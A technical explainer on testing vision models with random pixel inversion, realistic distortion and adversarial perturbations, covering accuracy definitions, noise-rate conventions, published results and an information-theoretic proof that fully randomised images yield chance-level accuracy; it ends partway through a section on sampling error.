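# Random corruption and realistic distortion as robustness tests for vision models, and what accuracy at chance level means

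## Three ways to test a vision model on damaged images

Robustness testing measures how well a vision model, a program that interprets images, keeps working when the images are damaged. The damage can come from random noise, from printing and photographing, or from a person who alters an image to make the program fail. Robustness matters in practice for text-recognition software. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) lists receipts, passports, cheques and number plates among the things such software reads. Few of these are still in their original condition when they are photographed.

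### What the models do, and how testers score them

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as 0 to 9 for handwritten digits. It computes a confidence between 0 and 1 for each label, with all the confidences adding up to 1, and returns the label with the highest. Engineers fit these computations to a training set, a large collection of correctly labeled images.

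A vision-language model takes text as well as an image and usually returns text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides it into three components. A visual encoder converts the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), often by cutting it into square patches of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels and computing a vector for each. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, generates the reply piece by piece. A fusion mechanism feeds the image vectors into the language model's calculations so the reply can depend on the image.

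A tester can use such a model as a digit classifier by asking "Which digit is this?" with every image and matching the reply to one of the ten labels. We can therefore write $f(x)$ for the label that either kind of model gives to the image $x$. This notation does not include the wording of the question, which a vision-language model also receives and which can sometimes reveal part of the answer.

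Accuracy is the share of test images on which $f(x)$ equals the correct label $y$. Testers compute it on images kept out of training, usually to estimate the chance of a right answer on a new image. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that this inference is legitimate when the test data are independent of the model, the images are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. Yadav and Bottou (2019) calculate in *Cold Case* that an error rate near 1% on 10,000 images has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points either way.

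All of this holds only for the population that supplied the test images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the benchmark as essentially solved. That figure is for clean digits that resemble the training digits. It implies nothing definite about accuracy on digits photographed on crumpled forms under a desk lamp, which come from a different population. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) classifies this as a covariate shift, meaning that the statistics of the images change while the task stays the same. A damage test measures accuracy on such a shifted population, and most of the difficulty in interpreting the result comes from how the tester chose the shift.

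### One digit, damaged three ways

MNIST digits, for example, began as black-and-white images of 128 by 128 pixels. The dataset's creators shrank them to fit a 20 by 20 box, then centred them in a 28 by 28 frame. Shrinking introduced greys along the edges of the strokes, as Yadav and Bottou recount in their reconstruction of the process. A tester can restore pure black and white by thresholding the image, which turns every pixel darker than some cut-off black and the rest white. Text-recognition systems typically threshold their input before classifying it, so the simplification is less artificial than it looks.

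The result is a list of 784 numbers, each 0 for black or 1 for white, and each image has one of ten possible labels. People can read essentially every digit in MNIST, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), so there is little dispute about the right answers before the images are damaged. Suppose the digit is a 3, drawn in black on white, with a stroke that covers 100 of the 784 pixels.

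For random corruption, the tester inverts each pixel independently with probability $p = 0.1$, called the inversion rate. On average 78 pixels change, and the count is usually between about 60 and 95. Around ten of the changes turn stroke pixels white, and the other 68 or so turn background pixels black. The procedure doesn't depend on where the stroke is or which model is being tested.

For realistic distortion, the tester prints the 3, photographs the sheet at an angle and thresholds the photograph. Ink spreads into the paper and thickens the stroke. The angle squeezes one side of the digit and shifts it within the frame. If a shadow falls across the sheet, thresholding may turn a whole corner of grey paper solid black. Unlike random inversion, this damage comes in patches and follows the shape of the digit, since ink spreads only where there is ink. It can alter a great many pixels and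 leave a perfectly legible 3. (Testers often simulate these steps in software, because printing and photographing thousands of digits is slow.)

For an adversarial perturbation, someone who knows the model picks the pixels to change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, assume this adversary has complete access to the network, including all its parameters, while Balkanski and colleagues assume only that the adversary can submit images and see the confidences. In both cases, a perturbation budget limits how much the adversary may change. With a budget of five pixels, the adversary looks for the five inversions that push the output furthest from 3, and the best five for one model may have no effect on another.

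### Averages and worst cases

Ordinary accuracy is a probability over images and labels drawn from the population:

$$A = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

Each kind of damage changes what goes inside the brackets. For random corruption, let $n$ be a pattern of 784 independent coin tosses, each coming up 1 with probability $p$, and let $x \oplus n$ be the image with the pixels inverted wherever $n$ is 1. Then

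$$A_{\text{random}}(p) = \Pr_{(x,y),\,n}\big[f(x\oplus n)=y\big]$$

This is an average over a fully specified noise distribution, in which each pattern that inverts exactly $k$ pixels has probability $p^k(1-p)^{784-k}$.

For realistic distortion, let $c$ be one run of the physical process, with its particular sheet of paper, camera angle and lamp:

$$A_{\text{realistic}} = \Pr_{(x,y),\,c}\big[f(c(x))=y\big]$$

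Accuracy under realistic distortion is also an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness in essentially this way, with each corruption weighted by an approximation to how often it occurs in the world. These weights are hard to establish because, for example, nobody has measured how often people photograph receipts at each angle. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, make a similar criticism of average-case measures in general, which assume a known distribution of damage that testers rarely have in practice. The designers of a realistic test therefore choose a mixture of defects and strengths that seems reasonable to them, and the score depends on that choice. Random inversion avoids this problem only because it isn't meant to represent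 any particular printer or camera.

For adversarial perturbations there is no distribution of damage at all. An image counts as a success only if the model gets it right under every change the budget allows:

$$A_{\text{adversarial}}(k) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x')=y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le k\big]$$

Here $d$ is a distance between images and $k$ is the budget. A single bad $x'$ out of trillions makes the image count as a failure. The average is only over the test images, and for each one the adversary chooses the most harmful $x'$.

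Papers define this last quantity in more than one way. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the minimum outside the probability, which, read literally, means that the adversary must find one change and apply it to every image in the population. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) puts the worst case inside the average, so the adversary can choose a different change for each image. This extra freedom can lower the score but never raise it. The formula above uses the second definition.

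A tester can estimate average accuracy by damaging the test images at random, running the model and counting the correct answers. Finding the worst case requires a search. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to invert exactly five pixels out of 784, so nobody tries them all for every image. Testers instead run an attack, a procedure that searches efficiently for harmful changes, and report robust accuracy, the share of images that the strongest attack they tried failed to break. Carlini and Wagner point out that this figure is an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it. A weak attack gives a high figure that carries little information. Testers can also try to prove that no allowed change can alter the output, which gives a guarantee but is much harder.

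Random sampling cannot replace the adversary's search. At an inversion rate of 0.1, the five pixels the adversary chose all flip in one of every 100,000 damaged copies on average, and about 78 other pixels flip with them. The chance that exactly those five flip is around 2 in $10^{41}$.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that a worst-case score can't exceed an average-case score if the noise always stays within the adversary's budget. If no permitted change makes the model misclassify an image, then no random draw from those changes does either. The running example doesn't meet this condition, because its noise inverts about 78 pixels and its adversary may invert only five, so either score could be the lower one. Raising the budget to cover everything the noise could do doesn't help, because that takes all 784 pixels, and an adversary with 784 pixels can replace the 3 with any image. Any model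 that doesn't give every image the same label would then score zero.

### Measuring the size of a change

A budget needs a distance, and three are in common use. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

- The $\ell_0$ distance is the number of pixels that differ between two images.
- The $\ell_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
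- The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest difference at any single pixel.

Shifting every pixel of a 28 by 28 greyscale image by 0.1 gives an $\ell_0$ distance of 784, an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.8 and an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.1, so the same change is large by one measure and small by another. On black-and-white images, inverting a pixel always changes its value by 1. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is therefore 1 whether one pixel is inverted or all 784, and the $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the number of inverted pixels. That leaves $\ell_0$ as the natural choice, and Balkanski and colleagues use it. It is the Hamming distance of coding theory, the number of positions at which two strings of bits differ.

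None of the three measures what a person sees, as Carlini and Wagner note. Inverting all 784 pixels of the digit is the largest possible $\ell_0$ change, yet anyone can read the resulting white 3 on black. Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, show an MNIST 3 that becomes a 5 when only 20 pixels change.

### The assumption that the answer stays the same

All three formulas for damaged images use the same $y$, the label of the undamaged image. After damaging an image of a 3, the tester still counts "3" as the correct answer. This assumes that the damage preserves the label, an assumption that often goes unstated. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) state it explicitly for both random and adversarial changes in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, and note that work on random corruption commonly makes it.

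In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) distinguish three ways to score a model's output on a damaged image. A tester can compare it with the true label of the original image, the true label of the damaged image, or the model's own output on the original. Suppose the damage turns an image of a 3 into a 5, and the model answers "3" both before and after. The model is right by the original label and consistent with its earlier output, but wrong by the label of the damaged image. If it switches to "5", it is right only by the label of the damaged image.

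Diochnos and colleagues favour scoring against the true label of the damaged image, which is the only one of the three methods that always identifies a real mistake. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes relevant perturbations, which change the true class, from irrelevant ones, which do not, but still uses the original label because the true class of a perturbed input is usually unavailable. Collecting new human labels for 10,000 test images at many strengths of damage would be expensive. Reusing the original labels costs nothing and gives correct scores wherever the damage is irrelevant.

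Some designers check that people can still recognize the damaged images. For *MNIST-C*, a set of damaged digits, Mu and Gilmer (2019) tuned the strength of each kind of damage so that a person would still see the original digit, and confirmed this by looking at the images. This check works well for blur and fog on a few thousand digits. It works less well for an adversary allowed to change a set number of pixels, because that limit is fixed in advance for all images, and changing 20 pixels may be harmless on one digit but change what a person sees in another.

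The assumption can fail in two ways. Tramèr and colleagues describe both by imagining a labelling oracle, an ideal judge that assigns every possible image either its true label or a "garbage class" for images that show nothing a person could label. Damage can change an image's label, as with the 3 and the 5, or move the image into the garbage class. An adversary is more likely to change the label, since 20 well-placed pixels can redraw a stroke. Random inversion at a high enough rate moves the image into the garbage class instead, with no particular pixel at which the 3 stops being a 3. Either can happen in a photograph, where a shadow can hide the whole digit and make it garbage, or a crease can close up one side and change its label.

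In either case, the image is still labeled "3", and the program still counts matches and reports an accuracy figure without any warning.

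## Random pixel inversion: how the test is run and read

Random inversion is easy to run because it needs only labelled images, a random number generator and one setting, the inversion rate $p$. The results are easy to misread, mostly because researchers use "rate" and $p$ for several different quantities.

### Running the test

To draw an accuracy curve, a tester goes through these steps:

1. Threshold every test image to pure black and white.
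2. For each pixel, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most $p$, invert the pixel. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Give the damaged image to the model and compare the answer with the original label.
4. Do this for every test image, with a new noise pattern for each, then repeat the whole pass several times and average the accuracies.
5. Move on to the next value of $p$, and finally plot accuracy against $p$.

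Step 2 is the method Murthy, Janani and Priya give in *Bayesian Restoration of Digital Images Employing Markov Chain Monte Carlo* for degrading a two-level image. Information theorists call it a binary symmetric channel, which flips each bit with the same probability whether the bit is 0 or 1.

Researchers use different thresholds. On the MNIST scale, where blank paper is 0 and full ink is 255, *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) uses a cut-off of 25. Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues (2026) use 50 in *The Neuromorphic Supremacy*, and Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) use the midpoint in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. The choice hardly matters on clean digits, because most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 255, as a histogram in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*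 (2019) shows. The 400 networks trained with the cut-off of 25 averaged 98.8% accuracy. The choice may matter more under noise, because a low cut-off counts the faint edges of a stroke as ink. This thickens the stroke, and thick strokes probably stay legible after more inversions than thin ones.

Some testers skip the coin tosses and invert a fixed share of the pixels, chosen at random, which is what Tsybina and colleagues did. At $p = 0.1$ that means exactly 78 inversions in every image, instead of a count that varies from image to image. The resulting curves should be nearly identical. (There is one oddity at 0.5: inverting exactly 392 of 784 pixels never changes whether the number of black pixels is odd or even, so a tiny scrap of information survives. No realistic classifier would use it.)

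The number of test images limits the precision of the accuracy curve. A model that guesses at random among ten digits will usually score between 8.8% and 11.2% on 2,500 images, the size of the test set in *The Neuromorphic Supremacy*. Averaging over more random draws of the noise reduces the variation caused by the noise, but not the variation caused by having few images.

A picture of 28 by 28 pixels is tiny for a vision-language model, so a tester will usually enlarge it, for example by turning each pixel into a block of 10 by 10. The test stays the same if the tester inverts pixels before enlarging the picture. Inverting the small pixels after enlarging makes the test far easier, because each original pixel now has 100 noisy copies. At $p = 0.4$, a majority vote within each block recovers about 98% of the original pixels. An inversion rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing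 the resolution at which the tester applied it.

### What "rate" can mean

Many programs replace pixels with random values instead of inverting them. If a program replaces each pixel with a random bit with probability $q$, the new bit matches the old one half the time, so the pixel is inverted with probability $q/2$. "50% noise" can therefore mean an inversion probability of $p = 0.5$, which leaves no information about the digit, or $p = 0.25$, which inverts about 196 of the 784 pixels.

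Ordinary salt-and-pepper noise replaces a chosen share of pixels with pure black or pure white, usually half each, regardless of their original values. On a black-and-white image, this is equivalent to inversion at half the stated rate. Tsybina and colleagues call their noise "salt and pepper" but describe inverting the chosen pixels, so their level of 0.3 corresponds to 0.6 in the usual sense. On a greyscale image, salt-and-pepper noise leaves isolated black or white pixels that stand out from their surroundings, while inverting a mid-grey pixel barely changes it.

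Some versions of the test change pixels in only one direction. *MNIST pixel attacks with Pytorch* (Trencseni, 2019) sets randomly chosen pixels to the ink colour, so most hits add specks to the background and hits on the stroke do nothing. Trencseni notes that the program can pick the same pixel twice. On average, 100 picks from 784 pixels hit about 94 different pixels.

Gaussian noise looks like a different kind of damage, but thresholding turns it into inversion. Add a normally distributed random number with standard deviation $s$ to each pixel, then threshold at 0.5. A pixel that started at 0 flips if its noise exceeds 0.5, and one that started at 1 flips if its noise falls below −0.5. Both have the probability

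$$p = 1 - \Phi(0.5/s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lee and colleagues point out this equivalence. For $s = 0.1$ the inversion rate is about 3 in 10 million, for $s = 0.5$ it is 0.16, and for $s = 1$ it is 0.31. Those are the three noise strengths in *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector* (2026), which describes binarised digits at $s = 1$ as barely identifiable by eye and reports a marked drop in a simulated network's accuracy there. The conversion only holds after thresholding. Before it, a value of 3.0 is much stronger evidence for a 1 than a value of 0.6, and thresholding throws that difference away.

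In blending, the tester mixes the image with noise, giving the noise a weight $w$ and the image $1 - w$. Suppose the image is black and white and the noise is uniform between 0 and 1. At $w = 0.5$, black pixels land between 0 and 0.5 and white ones between 0.5 and 1, so thresholding at 0.5 restores the original. At higher $w$, the two ranges overlap and thresholding starts to make errors.

| What the tester sets | Equivalent inversion rate | Setting equivalent to $p = 0.25$ | Setting that leaves nothing |
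|---|---|---|---|
| Invert with probability $p$ | $p$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Replace with a random bit, probability $q$ | $q/2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Keep with probability $\alpha$, otherwise invert | $1-\alpha$ | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Add Gaussian noise, then threshold | $1-\Phi(0.5/s)$ | $s = 0.74$ | none; approached as $s$ grows |
| Blend with uniform noise at weight $w$, then threshold | 0 up to $w = 0.5$, then $1 - 1/(2w)$ | 0.67 | 1 |

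*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) uses $p$ for replacement in one experiment and for blending in another. Both scales run from a clean image at 0 to pure noise at 1, but the same value of $p$ between those endpoints describes a different corruption on each scale.

In greyscale and colour images, a program can replace a pixel with any level or only with a level other than its current one. Murthy and colleagues use the second method and calculate that an image with $Q$ grey levels is fully random when a fraction $1 - 1/Q$ of its pixels has been changed, which is 0.5 for two levels and 0.996 for 256.

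A colour image usually stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Noise can replace all three together or each one separately. At a rate of 0.3, separate replacement changes at least one colour in about 66% of pixels but all three in fewer than 3%. Lee and colleagues trained a network with separate noise on photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. For 35% of the test photographs, the network correctly labelled more than half of 100,000 noisy copies in which noise replaced 90% of the values. At that rate, about 27% of pixels keep at least one original colour value, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble one another. A rate of 0.9 on a large photograph is therefore not comparable to the same rate on a small digit.

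### Why the scale should end at 0.5

A tester who plots $p$ all the way from 0 to 1 is really plotting two tests side by side. Inverting each pixel with probability 0.9 has exactly the same effect as inverting the whole image and then inverting each pixel again with probability 0.1. The result is a white 3 on black with light noise. In general, if $f'$ is the model that inverts its whole input and then applies $f$,

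$$A_{\text{random}}(f,\,1-p) = A_{\text{random}}(f',\,p)$$

The right half of the curve is the curve for negative images, drawn backwards. If a model treats an image and its negative alike, the two halves mirror each other.

The damage peaks at an inversion probability of $p = 0.5$, where every pixel is equally likely to be black or white and no model can beat guessing. Murthy and colleagues define $\beta = \ln\big((1-p)/p\big)$, which we can read as the weight of evidence in one pixel. It is 2.2 at $p = 0.1$, 0.85 at 0.3 and zero at 0.5. Above 0.5 it is negative, so a black pixel is evidence that the original was white. At $p = 0.9$ the weight is −2.2, so the pixels carry as much information as they did at 0.1, with the sign reversed. At $p = 1$ no information is lost, and inverting every pixel again restores the digit.

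A model that scores badly at $p = 1$ therefore lacks invariance to colour inversion, because it has learned that digits are dark on light, or the reverse. It can even score below chance if it consistently mistakes 3s in negative for some other digit. Whether a model can read negatives is a reasonable thing to test, and some benchmarks for vision-language models include colour inversion as a separate corruption, but it isn't a test of noise. The noise curve should stop at $p = 0.5$, with the score on clean negatives reported separately beside it.

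### The shape of the curve

Tsybina and colleagues measured accuracy curves on binarised MNIST that include all three common shapes. They trained several models on 7,500 clean digits, tested them at rising inversion rates, and ran each experiment ten times. Without noise, every model scored above 96%.

The first was a small convolutional network, which slides 3 by 3 filters over the image to detect local patterns. It was at chance from an inversion rate of 0.15 onwards. A collapse this early usually means that the model relies on something that even light noise removes, which here is probably the clean background. At 0.15, the running example of the 3 gains about 100 black specks on the blank part of the frame, as many as there are pixels in the stroke, and a small filter can respond to a speck as it would to the end of a line. An experiment with the same network supports this explanation.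 When the researchers first smoothed the noisy images with a standard image filter, without retraining the network, it performed comparably to models that stayed above 80% up to a rate of 0.3. This suggests that the images at 0.15 still contained enough information to identify the digits, but the network couldn't use it without the smoothing.

The accuracy of a small vision transformer, which relates every patch of the image to every other, declined gradually, to about 69% at $p = 0.2$ and 43% at $p = 0.3$. In a separate experiment with the same amount of training data, it reached about 82% at $p = 0.15$. A gradual decline like this suggests that the test images differ a lot in how much noise they can take before the model misclassifies them, so each increase in $p$ causes some more errors.

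The third shape is a plateau followed by a cliff. The researchers put a simulated network of brain cells in front of the transformer as a noise filter, and this hybrid kept about 93% up to a rate of 0.3 and 88% at 0.35. Even when they trained it afresh at each noise level, it reached only 90% at 0.35. A plateau is what we should expect from a model that pools evidence across many pixels. For a while there is evidence to spare, and then most images run short at around the same rate. (Another version of the hybrid stayed above 95% up to 0.35, but the researchers tested it only on the five digits for which they had prepared the filter. Guessing among five gives 20%, so its curve doesn't belong on the same axes.)

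The range of the horizontal axis can change the apparent shape of the accuracy curve. Trencseni expected accuracy to hold steady and then drop sharply, but found that it fell almost in a straight line as the number of altered pixels rose from 0 to 19. Those 19 pixels are only 2.4% of the image, so accuracy could either decline gently or collapse as more pixels are altered. Altered pixels should also stay within the normal range of values. In the same post, setting 20 pixels to 5 instead of 1 cut accuracy to about 50%.

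When Tsybina and colleagues added noise at a rate of 0.2 to the training images, every model improved on noisy tests. When they trained at the same noise rate as the test, the plain transformer scored 58% at a rate of 0.35. The version trained on clean images had scored 43% at the easier rate of 0.3.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues varied the training and test noise independently, using replacement noise on greyscale MNIST and averaging the results of 100 networks per point. The best training noise rate was close to the test rate. Clean training is therefore best for clean test images, and a network trained on noisy images loses some accuracy on clean ones. The loss can be modest, as networks trained only on digits with 75% of the pixels replaced, which people can hardly recognise, still scored 80% to 90% on clean digits. According to the researchers' analysis, a network trained on such heavy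 noise ends up comparing each new image with the average training image of each class, and averaging thousands of examples cancels most of the noise.

A curve for one fixed model shows how accuracy changes under noise the model wasn't trained to handle. A curve made by training a separate model for each noise level comes closer to showing what accuracy the damaged images still allow. Results for commercial vision-language models fall somewhere between the two and are hard to interpret, because outsiders rarely know how much noisy material was in the training data.

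### Blended noise on vision-language models

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, ran a noise test on photographs to find out how far vision-language benchmarks depend on the image. They had noticed that deleting three quarters of the image vectors cost two models only about 3 points on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in the picture. Their $p$ is a blend weight:

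$$I' = (1-p)\,I + p\,N$$

Here $I$ is the photograph and $N$ is random noise. At $p = 0.5$ the photograph keeps half its contrast under half-strength noise, and at $p = 0.75$ it keeps a quarter. These values of $p$ are not inversion rates, and at $p = 0.5$ the image is far from gone. The main results label the noise condition "blur", although it does not blur the image.

The researchers tested seven open models on 300 POPE questions, about 1,150 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, and about 2,370 questions from MME. The A-OKVQA questions also require general knowledge, and MME is a broad test of perception and reasoning. Because some models cannot run without an image, the "no image" condition uses a plain black image. Each table cell lists accuracy (%) in the order clean / $p = 0.5$ / $p = 0.75$ / no image.

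| Model | POPE | A-OKVQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 / 89 / 60 / 50 | 90 / 78 / 73 / 51 | 92 / 85 / 81 / 54 |
| InternVL3-8B | 98 / 93 / 71 / 50 | 88 / 77 / 70 / 48 | 89 / 82 / 80 / 56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97 / 91 / 71 / 50 | 89 / 76 / 70 / 47 | 88 / 84 / 79 / 52 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94 / 78 / 54 / 57 | 84 / 70 / 66 / 46 | 83 / 75 / 73 / 56 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 / 90 / 65 / 50 | 86 / 75 / 70 / 47 | 81 / 76 / 73 / 51 |
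| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94 / 90 / 72 / 50 | 77 / 69 / 64 / 38 | 80 / 74 / 72 / 50 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 95 / 92 / 75 / 51 | 82 / 70 / 64 / 47 | 79 / 74 / 71 / 51 |

At $p = 0.75$, every model except Gemma on POPE still beat its own no-image score, usually by a wide margin. Gemma scored 54% against 57% without the image, a difference within the margin of error, which is nearly 6 points either way for 300 questions. On MME, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.75 lowered no model's score by more than 5 points.

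Lan and colleagues take the small losses as evidence that benchmark accuracy is insensitive to severe damage. The noise results alone support this only weakly, because the damage may not be severe. Suppose the noise is uniform and independent at each pixel. At $p = 0.75$, a bright object on a dark background keeps a contrast of 0.25, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.22. Averaging over a 16 by 16 pixel patch cuts the noise to 0.014, so the object stands out clearly. A model that can find a bus in such a picture is using the image. The researchers' experiments that masked or replaced the object itself test their claim more directly.

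When the researchers repeated the POPE test with "unknown" as a third possible answer, four of the seven models answered "no" to every question about the black picture used in the no-image test, and two more almost always did. "No" is correct for a black picture, but the benchmark scores it against the original photograph, for which about half the correct answers are "yes". A model that always answers "no" therefore gets a no-image score of about 50%.

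The third option also changed some noise scores considerably. At $p = 0.75$, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and its accuracy fell to 15%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The score fell because every "unknown" counted as a mistake, not because the model had become worse at seeing. It was right on nearly four in five of the questions it did answer. Gemma behaved similarly, with 78% "unknown" and 13% accuracy. LLaVA and Qwen3-VL-8B never chose "unknown" at that noise level, and scored 74% and 70%.

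## Why a fully randomised image gives chance-level accuracy

At an inversion rate of 0.5, every model that sees only the damaged image scores at chance level, however good it is. The proof is short and needs three conditions:

- The tester inverts each pixel with probability exactly 0.5, independently of the others.
- The noise does not depend on the image, its label or the model.
- The damaged image is the model's only evidence about the label.

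An ordinary test of a digit classifier meets all of these conditions. Tests of vision-language models often fail the one about evidence, because the question and the answer options can reveal part of the answer.

### The proof

Each pixel of the handwritten 3 ends up black with probability 0.5, whether it started black or white. Its final colour therefore gives no information about its original colour.

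The same holds for the whole image. Let $x$ be the original and $z$ the damaged version. The noise turns $x$ into $z$ only if it inverts exactly those pixels where the two differ and leaves the rest alone. Each of the 784 coin tosses has to land the right way, so

$$\Pr[z \mid x] = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{784}$$

The right-hand side does not contain $x$. Each of the roughly $10^{236}$ possible black-and-white images is equally likely, whether the tester started with a 3, a 7 or a blank frame. The noise could produce a perfect 7 by chance, but it is exactly as likely to do so from a 3 as from a 7.

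Since $z$ has the same distribution for every original, it has the same distribution for every label, which makes $z$ and the label $y$ independent. The model computes its answer $f(z)$ from $z$, perhaps with some random numbers of its own, so the answer is independent of $y$ too. Let $q_k$ be how often the model answers $k$, and $\pi_k$ the share of test images whose label is $k$. The model answers $k$ on an image labelled $k$ with probability $q_k\pi_k$, and adding up over all $K$ labels gives the accuracy:

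$$\Pr[f(z)=y]=\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\,\pi_k$$

With equally frequent classes, every $\pi_k$ is $1/K$. Since the $q_k$ add up to 1, the accuracy is exactly $1/K$, whatever the model tends to guess. Suppose a digit classifier labels 70% of noise patterns as 8 and the other 30% as 3. It gets 70% of the 8s right, 30% of the 3s and none of the other digits, which comes to 0.07 + 0.03 = 10% of all images. Answering 8 every time also gives 10%. Memorising the test set would not help either, because the randomised image contains no information about which original it came from.

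The $q_k$ add up to 1 only if every answer is on the list of labels, so a model that declines to answer half the time scores 5% on ten digits instead of 10%.

The same argument works for greyscale and colour images, with any corruption whose output has the same distribution whatever the input, such as replacing every pixel with a random grey level or colour. Gaussian noise of finite strength doesn't qualify, since brighter pixels still come out slightly brighter on average.

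Bayes' rule gives another way to see the result. Tadaki and Inoue, in *Multi-State Image Restoration by Transmission of Bit-Decomposed Data*, use it to reconstruct a picture damaged by a faulty fax machine. Their method weighs how well a candidate picture matches the received pixels against how plausible the candidate is in advance, given that neighbouring pixels in natural pictures tend to be alike. When $p = 0.5$, every candidate matches the received pixels equally well, so only its plausibility in advance counts. An image-restoration program can still return a convincing picture from pure static, but the picture will reflect the program's assumptions and have no connection to the original.

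The result also makes $p = 0.5$ a useful check on the testing program itself. If a digit classifier scores 25% there on a large test set, information about the labels is reaching it by some other route. File names might include the digit, or a tester might show a chatbot all the 0s, then all the 1s, in a single conversation. The random number generator might also restart for every image and so apply the same noise pattern each time, which a model could learn and undo. (Accuracy below chance can also occur when the damage depends on the image and the model, as it does when an adversary chooses it.)

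### Just below 0.5

At 0.49, the proof no longer applies, but information theory still limits what any model can achieve. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Naming one of ten equally likely digits takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

The capacity of a noisy channel is the most information that can get through it, on average, per use. Here each pixel is one use of the binary symmetric channel, and its capacity is

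$$C(p) = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An undamaged black-or-white pixel can carry one bit. If the pixel flips with probability $p$, its capacity falls to $1 - H(p)$ bits, where the entropy $H(p)$ measures our uncertainty about whether it flipped. Capacity is about 0.53 bits at $p = 0.1$, 0.19 at 0.25, 0.029 at 0.4 and zero at 0.5. Near 0.5 it is roughly $2.9\,(0.5-p)^2$, so halving the distance to 0.5 leaves about a quarter of the information.

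Since the noise hits each pixel independently, the whole image can carry at most $784\,C(p)$ bits about the original. The data-processing inequality extends this limit to the model's answer. It is a theorem that no computation on a signal can increase the information the signal holds about its source. The label determines what sort of image we start with, the image and the noise determine the damaged copy, and the damaged copy determines the answer. Hence

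$$I(y;f(z)) \;\le\; I(x;z) \;\le\; 784\,C(p)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning the other. A bigger model or a cleverer filter cannot get around this. Even the smoothing that rescued the small network of Tsybina and colleagues added no information.

Fano's inequality converts a limit on information into a limit on accuracy. For $K$ equally likely labels, a model with accuracy $A$ (at or above $1/K$) must have received at least this much information:

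$$I \;\ge\; \log_2 K - H(A) - (1-A)\log_2(K-1)$$

For ten digits, the right-hand side is zero when $A$ is 10% and 3.3 bits when $A$ is 100%. At $p = 0.49$ the image carries at most 0.23 bits, so $A$ can be at most 30%. Textbooks often simplify the inequality by replacing $H(A)$ with its largest possible value, 1, which gives a slightly weaker limit of 34%.

| Inversion rate | Capacity per pixel (bits) | Limit for 784 pixels (bits) | Highest possible accuracy on ten digits |
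|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 416 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 148 | no limit |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 23 | no limit |
| 0.45 | 0.0072 | 5.7 | no limit |
| 0.47 | 0.0026 | 2.0 | 81% |
| 0.48 | 0.0012 | 0.90 | 55% |
| 0.49 | 0.00029 | 0.23 | 30% |
| 0.495 | 0.00007 | 0.06 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

These ceilings overestimate the accuracy achievable on digits. Capacity is the information that gets through when the original pixels are like fair coin tosses, half of them black and each unrelated to its neighbours, but digit images are mostly blank. If they average 100 ink pixels, like the running example, the limit at $p = 0.49$ drops from 0.23 to 0.10 bits and the ceiling from 30% to 23%. Both drop further once we allow for neighbouring pixels being alike. "No limit" in the table means only that this argument cannot rule out perfect accuracy. At $p = 0.4$ the limit of 23 bits is about seven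 times what naming a digit takes, but the bits that survive may not be the ones that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

The limit also grows with the number of pixels. A black-and-white scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels can carry up to about 290 bits at $p = 0.49$, which is in principle far more than is needed to identify a digit. At exactly $p = 0.5$, the limit is zero for an image of any size.

### How far a measured score strays from chance

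The proof gives the expected accuracy, and a measured score scatters around it. For $N$ test images and ten equally frequent classes, the standard deviation of a random guesser's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{N}}$$

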